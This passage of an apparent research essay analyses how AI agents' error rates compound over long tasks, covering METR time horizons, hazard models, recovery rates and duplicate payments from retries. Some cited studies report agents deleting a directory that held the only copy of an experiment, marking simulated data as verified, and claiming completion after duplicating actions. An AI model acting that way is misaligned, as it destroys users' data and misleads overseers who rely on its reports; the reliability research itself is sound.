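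Even on METR's own tasks, the absolute time horizons are less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A small change in an agent's success rate can therefore change its horizon a lot within that range, which includes the 80% horizons of both 2025 agents in the table.

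METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. The one sixty-ninth rule is therefore an extrapolation that can't be checked against METR's measurements.

### LeCun's argument

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that current language models are doomed. These models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LeCun supposed that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

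The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over the assumption that the chance of an error is the same at every token, regardless of what came before. Many tokens, such as the second half of a name, are almost certain given the preceding ones, so the number of tokens overstates the number of chances to go wrong. If the risk per token falls quickly enough as an answer proceeds, the chance of a correct answer need not shrink to zero.

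The argument also assumes that every error ruins the result and can't be repaired. This is plausible when a model writes an essay in one pass, because a false sentence stays in the text. But an agent's output is mostly intermediate work, and only the final state counts. The agent can run a test, read the error message and change the code. Some errors, such as calls that the harness rejects, never take effect.

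LeCun's assumptions fit irreversible writes much better. Nobody can undo a payment to a thief or a password leak, however well the agent performs afterwards. For these actions, (1 − p)ⁿ is a reasonable first model, where n is the number of irreversible writes and p is the chance that each one is wrong.

The record since 2023 is the strongest evidence against the claim that only a redesign would help. If an agent completes half of the tasks that require 100,000 tokens, its hazard, or chance of a fatal error, is about 7 in a million per token. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one work week is measured at 50% success, the average hazard per minute of human work has fallen about 40-fold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in models that still write one token after another. A defender of LeCun could answer that tools, tests and new training methods amount to the redesign. That would preserve his prediction, but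 it would mean abandoning his claim about step-by-step generation. Any constant hazard still limits the length of tasks an agent can reliably complete. With a half-life of one week, for example, an agent would complete only 6% of four-week tasks.

### Repeating a task and lengthening it

Many deployed agents do the same short task over and over, such as processing refunds. The usual measure of their consistency is pass^k, the probability that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, introduced it in 2024 with its benchmark τ-bench. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

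pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the tasks

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. With five successes in six attempts and k = 3, the estimate is C(5, 3)/C(6, 3) = 10/20, or 50%. Cubing the success rate of 5/6 would give 58%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average.

Averaging over tasks matters even more. Around its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of METR's tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt is then 50%, and the results for eight pieces of work depend on what they are:

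| Eight pieces of work | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| The same task eight times (pass^8) | 33.5% |
| Eight different tasks chosen at random | 0.4% |
| One task eight times as long, with a constant hazard | 0.4% |

The first figure is so much higher because an agent that can do a task can usually do it again. It may also be too high, since rare failures may not show up in six attempts. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row.

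The last two figures are equal only because the example gives both the same 50% chance per piece. An agent starts each separate task afresh, but in a long task it has to work with whatever it did earlier. METR likewise treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Success on many short tasks therefore does not show how an agent will do on a long one.

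Like any other score for task success, pass^k does not distinguish harmful failures from harmless ones. An analyst can estimate the chance that k runs of a task all avoid harm by replacing "success" with "no harm" in the same formula. The expected number of harms is simpler to calculate. It is k times the average number per run, but that average does not show which tasks cause the harm. An agent that harms somebody in 1% of runs may do so occasionally on every task, or every time on one task in a hundred. In the second case, the operator can prevent all the harm by taking that task away from the agent.

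## Error rates that change during a run

When the hazard differs from step to step, the chance that a run is still free of errors after n steps is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the hazard at step t, and the constant-rate formula is the special case in which every hₜ equals p. The three invented agents below have the same average hazard over 100 steps, about 1%, and are about equally likely to finish those steps without an error. Their chances of having made no error differ a great deal before and after step 100.

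| Hazard | Clean at step 50 | Clean at step 100 | Clean at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 2% at step 100, and keeps rising | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| Stays at 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| Falls steadily from 2% to 0 at step 100, and stays there | 47% | 37% | 37% |

An analyst who counted only the clean runs at step 100 could not tell these agents apart. How the error rate changes during the run also affects the expected harm of a 100-step run. If the run ends with a payment and every earlier step went well, the chance of getting the payment wrong is 2% for the first agent, 1% for the second and zero for the third.

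### Why a hazard might rise or fall

The per-step error rate can rise during a run because the agent has more text to keep track of, or because later steps depend on more of the earlier work. It can fall if the hard decisions come first. For example, an agent that has found the right file and understood the request may have only routine edits left.

Earlier errors can also cause later ones. This can't raise the hazard of the first error, but it raises the overall error rate, and the hazard of a fatal failure if small errors lead up to that failure. Practice at repairing errors has the opposite effect. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error went on to recover from 57% of later errors, and from 76% of later errors of the same type.

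Whether the hazard seems to rise or fall during a run also depends on how the analyst dates failures. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Dating those failures by their symptoms could make the hazard seem to rise, while dating them by the first error could make it seem to fall.

### Mistakes planted in the history

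*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested seven models on a task so simple that its main difficulty was length. The prompt assigned numbers to many five-letter words, and on each turn the model received one word and added its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

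To find out why, the team rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which the team attributes to the longer context. Accuracy fell further as the team planted more errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

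Only the test with a correct history measures the hazard, because the hazard is defined for runs in which nothing has gone wrong yet. The hazard rose for the smaller models and hardly changed for the largest. The planted errors show how mistakes multiply after the first one.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected by earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns had helped. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the task, adding numbers, is very different from agent work. The team also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled the same effect, but they had no control group.

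*The Cost of Failure* (2026), a newer study of agents that included advanced closed models, found that agents were less likely to succeed after errors appeared in their history. The paper notes that a difficult task can cause both the errors and the lower success rate, so the correlation alone does not show that the earlier errors reduced later success.

### Evidence from longer runs

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, removed part of this difficulty by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks with real software, three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs by other model families had used, and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. In 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, a deviation made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate, compared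 with a baseline of 18.1%. Successful and failed runs differed little in their choice of tools until about three quarters of the way through.

But a deviation is not necessarily an error. An agent that picks an unusual but suitable tool may well call it several times in a row, which would produce the same pattern. The increase was 20.7 points in successful runs and 24.7 in failed ones, so most of it occurs whether or not the run fails. The models are also at least about a year old, and the best completed only 38.6% of the tasks.

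Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on four artificial tasks. In long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and Mittal concludes that the hazard rises. But the wrong steps appear to include some that were wrong only because an earlier step was. In one task, for example, the model edits a string repeatedly, and a single wrong edit spoils every later result. If a 30-step run had a constant hazard of 5% per step and the agent never repaired a mistake, the share of correct steps would still fall from 76% in the first third to 27% in the last.

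Mittal's task with tool calls gives better evidence that the error rate rises during a run. The agent follows a hidden chain in which each call reveals the next link. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of two and four links, 87% of the time on eight, and 13% on sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, 87% success at eight links would imply 76% at sixteen. The percentages could come from as few as 15 runs per length, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

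The two studies with artificial tasks had opposite results when they trimmed the context. Sinha and colleagues improved accuracy by showing the model only its most recent turns, whereas in Mittal's tests a shortened history made success fall faster as the task got longer. Sinha's task was to keep a running total, which needs only the latest answer, so old turns could only hurt accuracy. An agent that still needs something from the deleted text will do worse without it.

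*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) is the largest of these studies, with 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, sorted by how long a person would need. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. If a long task is treated as four short ones, a constant hazard would give a completion rate of 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, on the long tasks, but the model completed only 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than compounding alone would explain.

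The paper's other results do not support this conclusion. By the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on the long tasks. Qwen3 30B did better on the very long tasks (34.3%) than on the long ones. The factor of four is also doubtful, because short tasks take people up to five minutes and long ones take 30 to 120 minutes. With a factor of eight, the prediction would be 11%, and Qwen3 30B would have exceeded it. Human time is also a poor guide to the number of steps, since some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

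### The case for a falling hazard

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard behind the half-life model. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Engineers use these curves to describe parts whose risk of failure changes with age:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long tasks can be before success becomes unlikely. The hazard stays constant if the shape k is 1, rises if k is above 1, as with parts that wear out, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and that it was 0.37 for people.

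With k = 0.6, an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete 35% of two-day tasks, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. It would do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies. Its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon instead of 1/69. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon would be 37 seconds instead of ten minutes.

Ord warns against relying on such figures. METR's logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer, and the data don't show which curve is right.

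### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. It has a constant hazard of 0.1% per step on easy tasks and 5% per step on hard ones.

| | At the start | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks still free of errors | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard tasks still free of errors | 100% | 8% | 0.6% |
| All tasks still free of errors | 100% | 51% | 46% |
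| Hazard at the next step, all clean runs together | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The combined hazard falls about 20-fold because runs on hard tasks usually err early, so nearly all the runs still clean after 100 steps are on easy tasks. Statisticians call an unobserved difference of this kind frailty, a term from research on mortality. Frail people tend to die earlier, so a generation's death rate can rise more slowly with age than any one member's risk of death.

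The same example shows why averaging error rates is a mistake. The mean hazard is 2.55%, and an agent with that hazard at every step would finish 100 steps without an error 7.6% of the time, but the actual figure is 46%. When constant hazards differ between tasks, using the average hazard always underestimates the average success rate.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem affects METR's time horizons. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mix of tasks with constant hazards reproduces METR's fitted curve exactly. Other mixes reproduce it with hazards that rise within every task. By METR's figures, the 80% horizon was 18% of the 50% horizon for GPT-5 and 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, so neither curve can show whether the hazard rises or falls during a task.

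The Weibull fits have the same weakness. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a k of 0.53, which looks like a steeply falling hazard. A fitted k is therefore only a lower limit on the k within individual tasks. Ord had noted in a footnote to the 2025 essay that averaging different rates would make the hazard appear to fall.

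### What repeated runs add

Running every task more than once gives some of the missing information. If the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. If its results vary from run to run on every task, they differ less. Zhao turns this into a test for the direction of the hazard:

1. Run each task twice and record how often both runs succeed, for tasks of each length.
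2. Take the figure for one length, such as 50 steps, and find the length at which single runs succeed equally often.
3. If that length is 100 steps, the results match a constant hazard. A shorter length points to a rising hazard, and a longer one to a falling hazard.

The test works because two 50-step runs at a constant hazard carry the same total risk as one 100-step run. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two 50-step runs both succeed on 46% of tasks, and single 100-step runs succeed at the same rate. If the hazard rises during a run, doubling the length more than doubles the total risk, so the success rate of single runs falls to 46% before step 100. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter k, the ratio of the single-run length to the length of each paired run is 2^(1/k).

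The calculation requires that the two runs of a task be independent, apart from their shared difficulty, and that the mix of easy and hard tasks be the same at every length. Interpreting the result as a hazard within a task also requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first 50 steps of a 100-step task are as hard as a 50-step task. If long tasks are harder from the start, they fail more often, and the test wrongly indicates a rising hazard even when the hazard is constant throughout each run.

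METR's data can't rule this out, because no task in them comes in two lengths. Zhao proves that a better analysis of the final results would not help, because any results compatible with the prefix assumption could occur whether it is true or false. There is some reason to doubt the assumption for real tasks. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of runs on short tasks but in 25% on very long ones. The first part of a very long task may be bigger or harder than the first part of a short one.

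### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with a problem that can be any length. The model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the latest result by a number from one list and adds a number from the other. A 24-step problem is exactly the first half of a 48-step problem, so any difference in the model's performance on those 24 steps comes from the longer problem's added length.

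In the first of four experiments, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each of two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with reasoning switched on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the 24-step problems, but in only 573 of 800 on the 48-step problems, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Two more experiments with new problems found gaps of 9.5 to 14 points. The fourth experiment used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, with problems of 48 and 96 steps, and found a gap of 31.5 points.

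On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the difference, although they added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, they accounted for about half. Longer lists also made Qwen3-8B write more reasoning, so the experiments don't show whether the extra input or the extra output caused the mistakes.

The hazard also rose within individual runs. This result does not depend on the prefix assumption, because it compares two points in the same runs. If the hazard on a problem is constant or falling, the chance of getting 48 steps right is at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right. For Qwen3-8B, the average chance of getting 48 steps right across the problems was 50 to 63 percentage points below the average of that square. For gpt-oss-20b, the same comparison at 48 and 96 steps gave a shortfall of 13 points. Reasoning did not keep the hazard constant in this task, although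 it may protect a model from its earlier wrong answers, as Sinha and colleagues found.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and posed the second half as a new problem, the error rate returned to that of a short problem. Operators could divide long jobs in the same way if someone or something checks the intermediate result, since the second part may otherwise start from a wrong number. The effects may be larger or smaller in agents, because both models are small and the task involves no tools.

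### METR's data reconsidered

Zhao also applied the comparison of repeated runs to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. The main analyses found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, many results pointed to a rising hazard. The table shows how many of these models had a 95% interval that excluded both a constant and a falling hazard.

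| Runs compared | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs on the same task | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The comparison across batches matters because runs launched together may share a technical fault. Their outcomes would then agree more often than those of independent runs, which looks like a rising hazard. The last row shows that the result disappears in the newer release when tasks with estimated human times are excluded.

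For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k from all pairs is about 1.9, whereas a Weibull curve fitted to single runs would give a value below 1. But 1.9 describes the hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption holds, and in Zhao's experiments it failed in a way that makes k too high. METR's data therefore give an operator no reason to count on a falling hazard, but they don't reliably measure how fast it might rise either.

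### A projection from an average

Mittal's projections for longer tasks show how much the averaging error can matter. Mittal reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and describes using it to project success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. The projections cannot come from the mean, because 0.61⁸ is about 0.02 and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero.

Mittal's figures could come from calculating a success rate for each combination of model and task and then averaging them. Suppose a quarter of the combinations have a reliability of 99.95% per step, a fifth have 97.5% and the rest have 30%. The mean reliability per step is then 61%, and the average success rate is 41% at 8 steps and 25% at 100, close to Mittal's.

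If Mittal calculated the projections this way, they are valid averages over this collection of models and tasks, but they don't predict how any particular agent will perform. In the invented mix, an operator would see 95% success at 100 steps with one of the best combinations and none with one of the worst. Mittal is therefore right to advise measuring reliability on one's own tasks.

### Extrapolating beyond the tested length

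Within the tested range, an analyst can simply count the clean runs at each step, with no assumption about the shape of the hazard. To project further, it is safest to work as follows:

1. Group the tasks by type, and run each task several times to see how much difficulty varies within a type.
2. For each type, calculate the hazard over the last part of the tested range, using only runs that were clean when they reached it.
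3. Make one projection in which the hazard stays at that level, and another in which it keeps rising as it did within the tested runs. Assume a fall only if repeated runs of the same tasks show one.
4. Average the projected success rates, weighted by how often each type of task occurs in deployment. Never average the hazards first.
5. Try some runs at the intended length before relying on either projection.

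Suppose that out of 1,000 runs of equally difficult tasks, 950 are error-free at step 50 and 855 are still error-free at step 100. The agent made its first error in 5% of runs during the first 50 steps, and in 10% of the remaining runs during the next 50. If the rate stays at 10% per 50 steps, 69% of runs will be error-free at step 200. If the rate keeps doubling, to 20% and then 40%, 41% of runs will be error-free. Squaring the error-free share at step 100 would give 73%, which is higher than either figure.

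At step 300, the first projection gives 56% and the second gives zero, so the range is too wide to be useful. Twice the longest tested length is a sensible limit for planning, but even that can be too far, as the drop from 87% to 13% in Mittal's chain task shows. For irreversible writes, the operator should keep runs within the tested length or have someone check the state of the work before the agent continues.

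## Errors that are caught, repaired or made worse

An agent can make an error and still finish with the right result if it repairs the error in time. The share of error-free runs therefore understates how often runs end well. A harm estimate needs uₜ, the chance that an error takes effect before anyone repairs it. This chance depends on how fast agents repair their errors and how fast errors become impossible to undo.

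### A model with three states

Wang and colleagues describe a run as being in one of three states. It is clean if it contains no unrepaired error, contaminated if it contains an error that someone could still repair, and irreversibly failed once an error has done something that nobody can undo. Three rates govern the moves between these states:

- q is the chance, at each step, that a clean run becomes contaminated.
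- r is the chance, at each step, that a contaminated run becomes clean again.
- b is the chance, at each step, that a contaminated run fails irreversibly.

If cₜ and dₜ are the shares of runs that are clean and contaminated after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)cₜ + r dₜ

dₜ₊₁ = q cₜ + (1 − r − b)dₜ

and all other runs have failed. In the example that Wang and colleagues give, q is 3% and b is 5%. Raising r from 0 to 25% lifts the share of runs that have not failed by step 100 from about 0.1 to about 0.6. These values are illustrative and do not come from measurements of any agent. The last three rows of the table vary the same example.

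| q | r | b | Errors that become irreversible | Runs not failed at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 5% | 100% | 11% |
| 3% | 25% | 5% | 17% | 64% |
| 3% | 50% | 5% | 9% | 77% |
| 3% | 25% | 2.5% | 9% | 79% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5% | 17% | 79% |

A contaminated run can leave that state only through repair or irreversible failure, so the share of errors that eventually become irreversible is b/(r + b). If only irreversible effects cause harm, this fraction is the model's estimate of uₜ. Runs fail at a rate of roughly q × b/(r + b) per step, so halving q, halving b and doubling r all reduce failures by about the same amount here. Runs that have not failed may still contain an unrepaired error, as more than half of the surviving runs do in the first row.

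The model assumes that every error is equally easy to repair, which can make its survival estimates far too high. Suppose half of all errors have a 50% chance of being repaired at each step and the other half are never repaired. The average r is still 25%, but only 28% of runs survive to step 100, compared with 64% in the table. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) partly addresses this by using separate repair rates for malformed calls, which the harness rejects so that the agent finds out at once, and well-formed calls with the wrong content, which run without an error message. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a similar chain of states to agent logs, and warns that the results are meaningful only if the logs support the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one.

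### Measured recovery rates

Published recovery rates usually give the share of errors that an agent eventually repairs, whereas r is a chance per step. Li and Cai (2026), in *ReflectPO*, examined runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on customer-service and function-calling tasks. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged every step and found errors in 84% of runs and 19% of steps. Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of the wrong steps. It repaired all of its errors in 14% of the runs that contained any, but in only 3% of such runs on the customer-service tasks.

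If b is 5%, repairing 18.7% of errors corresponds to an r of about 1.2% per step. With q at 3%, about 17% of runs would survive to step 100. With an r of 25%, the agent would eventually repair 83% of its errors, far more than the 18.7% this model repaired.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs by a wider range of models, including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the team released the annotations as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. The agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake. This rate was 72% for fixing bugs in software repositories and 19% for command-line terminal tasks. Nearly three quarters of all runs were terminal tasks, so the overall figure mostly reflects those.

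Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In 76% of the software runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, but a failing test often exposed it and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents in the terminal usually noticed their mistakes but had no such check on their repairs. This explanation is plausible, though the two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

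TRAVERSE also shows why an analyst can't read r off a sequence of step labels. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3% of the time in the software runs and 5% in the terminal runs. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40% and 58% of the time. A correct step can follow an error without repairing it, so the 40% figure doesn't mean that software agents recover at a rate of 60% per step. Among the failed runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

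### Errors that agents find late

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested how recovery depends on the number of steps since the error. They collected 619 failed runs by six models on desktop tasks that often involve several applications. People identified the decisive error in each run and repaired any unrelated earlier errors. The team then restored the computer to its state at 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the decisive error and let the same model continue.

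Without help, GPT 5.5 recovered in 22% of these attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 24%. Neither is among the newest models. Recovery became less likely the later an attempt began, and the six models recovered in none of the 180 attempts that began 25 steps after the error. The agents could see only their last 20 screenshots, which by then no longer included the error.

That zero is weaker evidence than 180 attempts would suggest, because the recovery percentages imply that the three strongest models made at most 19 of them. If those models' true recovery rate were 10%, 19 attempts would still produce no successes about one time in seven. The other three models rarely recovered at any delay.

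When a model took over immediately after the error, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries involved slips such as a wrong click, and none involved a planning error. An average r is misleading because repair rates differ in this way between types of error. Hints helped with some of the harder errors. For the three strongest models combined, the recovery rate was 18% without a hint, 24% when they were told in the prompt that an error existed, and 37% when they were also told where it was.

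These rates are lower than an agent's overall recovery rate because Hu and colleagues started from runs that had failed. Their test therefore excluded errors that a model had repaired in runs where it completed the task.

The same selection affects the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One verification agent noted that some distances to gyms were simulated but still reported those gyms as verified. None of the 34 attempts to respond to a problem fully removed the error, but the method made that result almost inevitable because the annotators traced only errors that had led to the final failure. The finding about unused evidence is more useful because it shows that a second reader of the log could often have found evidence of the error, though it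 also rests on Claude's unchecked annotations.

### Repairing beliefs and repairing the world

An agent that discovers an error may need to repair both its own understanding of the task, such as a wrong assumption in its plan, and any changes it has already made outside itself. Repairing one can leave the other unrepaired.

Many agent systems save checkpoints to return the agent to an earlier point. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its changes to the outside world. For example, when an agent in the simulated company renamed its own account "Alex Turner", restoring the agent would not have changed the name back.

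A benchmark can record a success even when an agent fixes one error by causing a worse one. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build then worked, and the benchmark recorded a success, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often recovery does this kind of damage in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents write short programs to shop, send messages and make payments. If a program crashes halfway, its first few changes may already have taken effect. The agent sees an error message, rewrites the program and runs it again.

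Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 crashes, confirmed that some writes had gone through in 145, and could determine the outcome of 143 of those. Harm followed in 30 of the 143. When the sample is weighted to match the full collection, the harm rate is 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%. Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done. Four deleted unrelated data, such as the contents of a shopping cart that existed before the run. The other six made a wrong new write, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. In all 30 cases, the damage was still there at the end of the run.

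Nearly all the confirmed crashes involved the shopping app, and most of the models were old or small, so the 24.6% may not apply to current agents. Some of the wrong orders might have happened even without a crash. The results still mean that an estimate of r should not count every attempted repair as a success. Repair attempts have their own error rate, and an agent that makes more of them can end up doing more harm.

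### Retries that repeat a payment or message

Repeating an action, the most common harm in that study, is also the best understood. When a request to charge a card times out, the agent can't tell whether the charge failed or only the confirmation was lost. Sending the request again may charge the customer twice, and giving up may leave the bill unpaid.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the service carried out the request but its confirmation never arrived. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks without the fault. With it, they completed 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do. When the software simply retried after an error, 53% of trials produced a duplicate.

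With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, simple retries recovered 78% of tasks when the fault came before the service had changed anything, but 21% when it came just after a change. On four tasks where the fault interrupted a multi-part change, simple retries never worked.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in a simulation called LIMBO. When a confirmation went missing, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had happened before trying again, and produced duplicates in only 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still in transit, 56% of cases ended with a duplicate, because the check found nothing and the agent sent a second request. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of cases ended with a duplicate, because the agent received no error to prompt a check.

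Better reasoning can't fully solve the problem of delayed requests, because until a delayed request arrives, the agent can't distinguish it from a lost one. An agent that always completes the task after a lost request will therefore sometimes duplicate a delayed one. Waiting before the check works if the maximum delay is short and known. When delays in LIMBO ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of cases.

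The remedy that worked best in both studies was an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended action. If a service receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and does not act again. In LIMBO, making keys available for every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, with these results for each type of fault:

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys for every write |
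|---|---|---|
| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request delayed | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

(The table covers four models, one of them weaker than the rest.)

In UndoBench, keys that only some services recognised raised recovery from 21% to 33% for the two newer models. When every service recognised them, recovery was 97% with no duplicates.

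Keys fail if the agent changes them. In LIMBO, none of 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, so the remaining duplicates came from missing or altered keys. Trofimov and Novikov saw the same problem in a small pilot, where the model often invented a new key for an action it had already taken. The software around the model could instead derive the key from the content of each call. In their sample, this would have blocked every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have blocked necessary writes in 30 episodes, because two identical calls are sometimes two intended purchases.

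Another safeguard, automatic retries that the model could not see, lowered the share of LIMBO episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents duplicated fewer of the actions they had no way to check than of those they could check, because they usually asked a human operator about the ones they could not check. The simulated operator always knew the answer, but real operators may not.

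Users can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate. In 90% of the LIMBO episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An evaluation that counts only duplicates can also miss bad decisions that happened to cause no damage, so *RetryBench* (2026) scores whether a retry was justified separately from its effects.

All these rates were measured after faults that the researchers caused deliberately, so an operator estimating harm has to multiply them by how often such faults occur in its own systems. If one in 10,000 writes times out while the request is still in transit, a 56% duplicate rate means about one duplicate in 18,000 writes from this cause.

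### Why repair matters more in longer runs

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert, explains how errors accumulate as runs get longer. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert also encountered. One error can take the learner into a situation the expert never faced. Its training data don't cover that situation, so in the worst case it errs at every remaining step.

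Suppose each wrong step costs 1. In a run of T steps, an error at the first step can cost T, an error at the second can cost T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the run's length. If the learner can always get back on course within w steps, each error costs at most w and the total is at most εTw, which grows in proportion to length. With an error rate of 0.1% and w = 5, the limits are:

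| Steps in the run | Wrong steps if the agent never recovers | Wrong steps if it recovers within five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 1 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) turned this into a training method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner retrains with those labels added to its data. The total loss then grows linearly with the number of steps, if the expert could recover from any single mistake with little added loss.

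A result from Hu and colleagues fits this theory. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of recovery from real failures, and its unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.3%. Training on a similar amount of error-free work left the rate at 0.35%, although the model completed more tasks from a clean start. The recovery training did not help when the error was 20 or more steps old.

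The linear limit doesn't apply to irreversible writes, because even an expert couldn't recover from one. An error of this kind can be usefully corrected only before the agent makes the write.

### Checking by repetition

Asking a model for the same decision several times can catch an error before it takes effect. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER. Using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, MAKER solved a 20-disc version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. It made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly.

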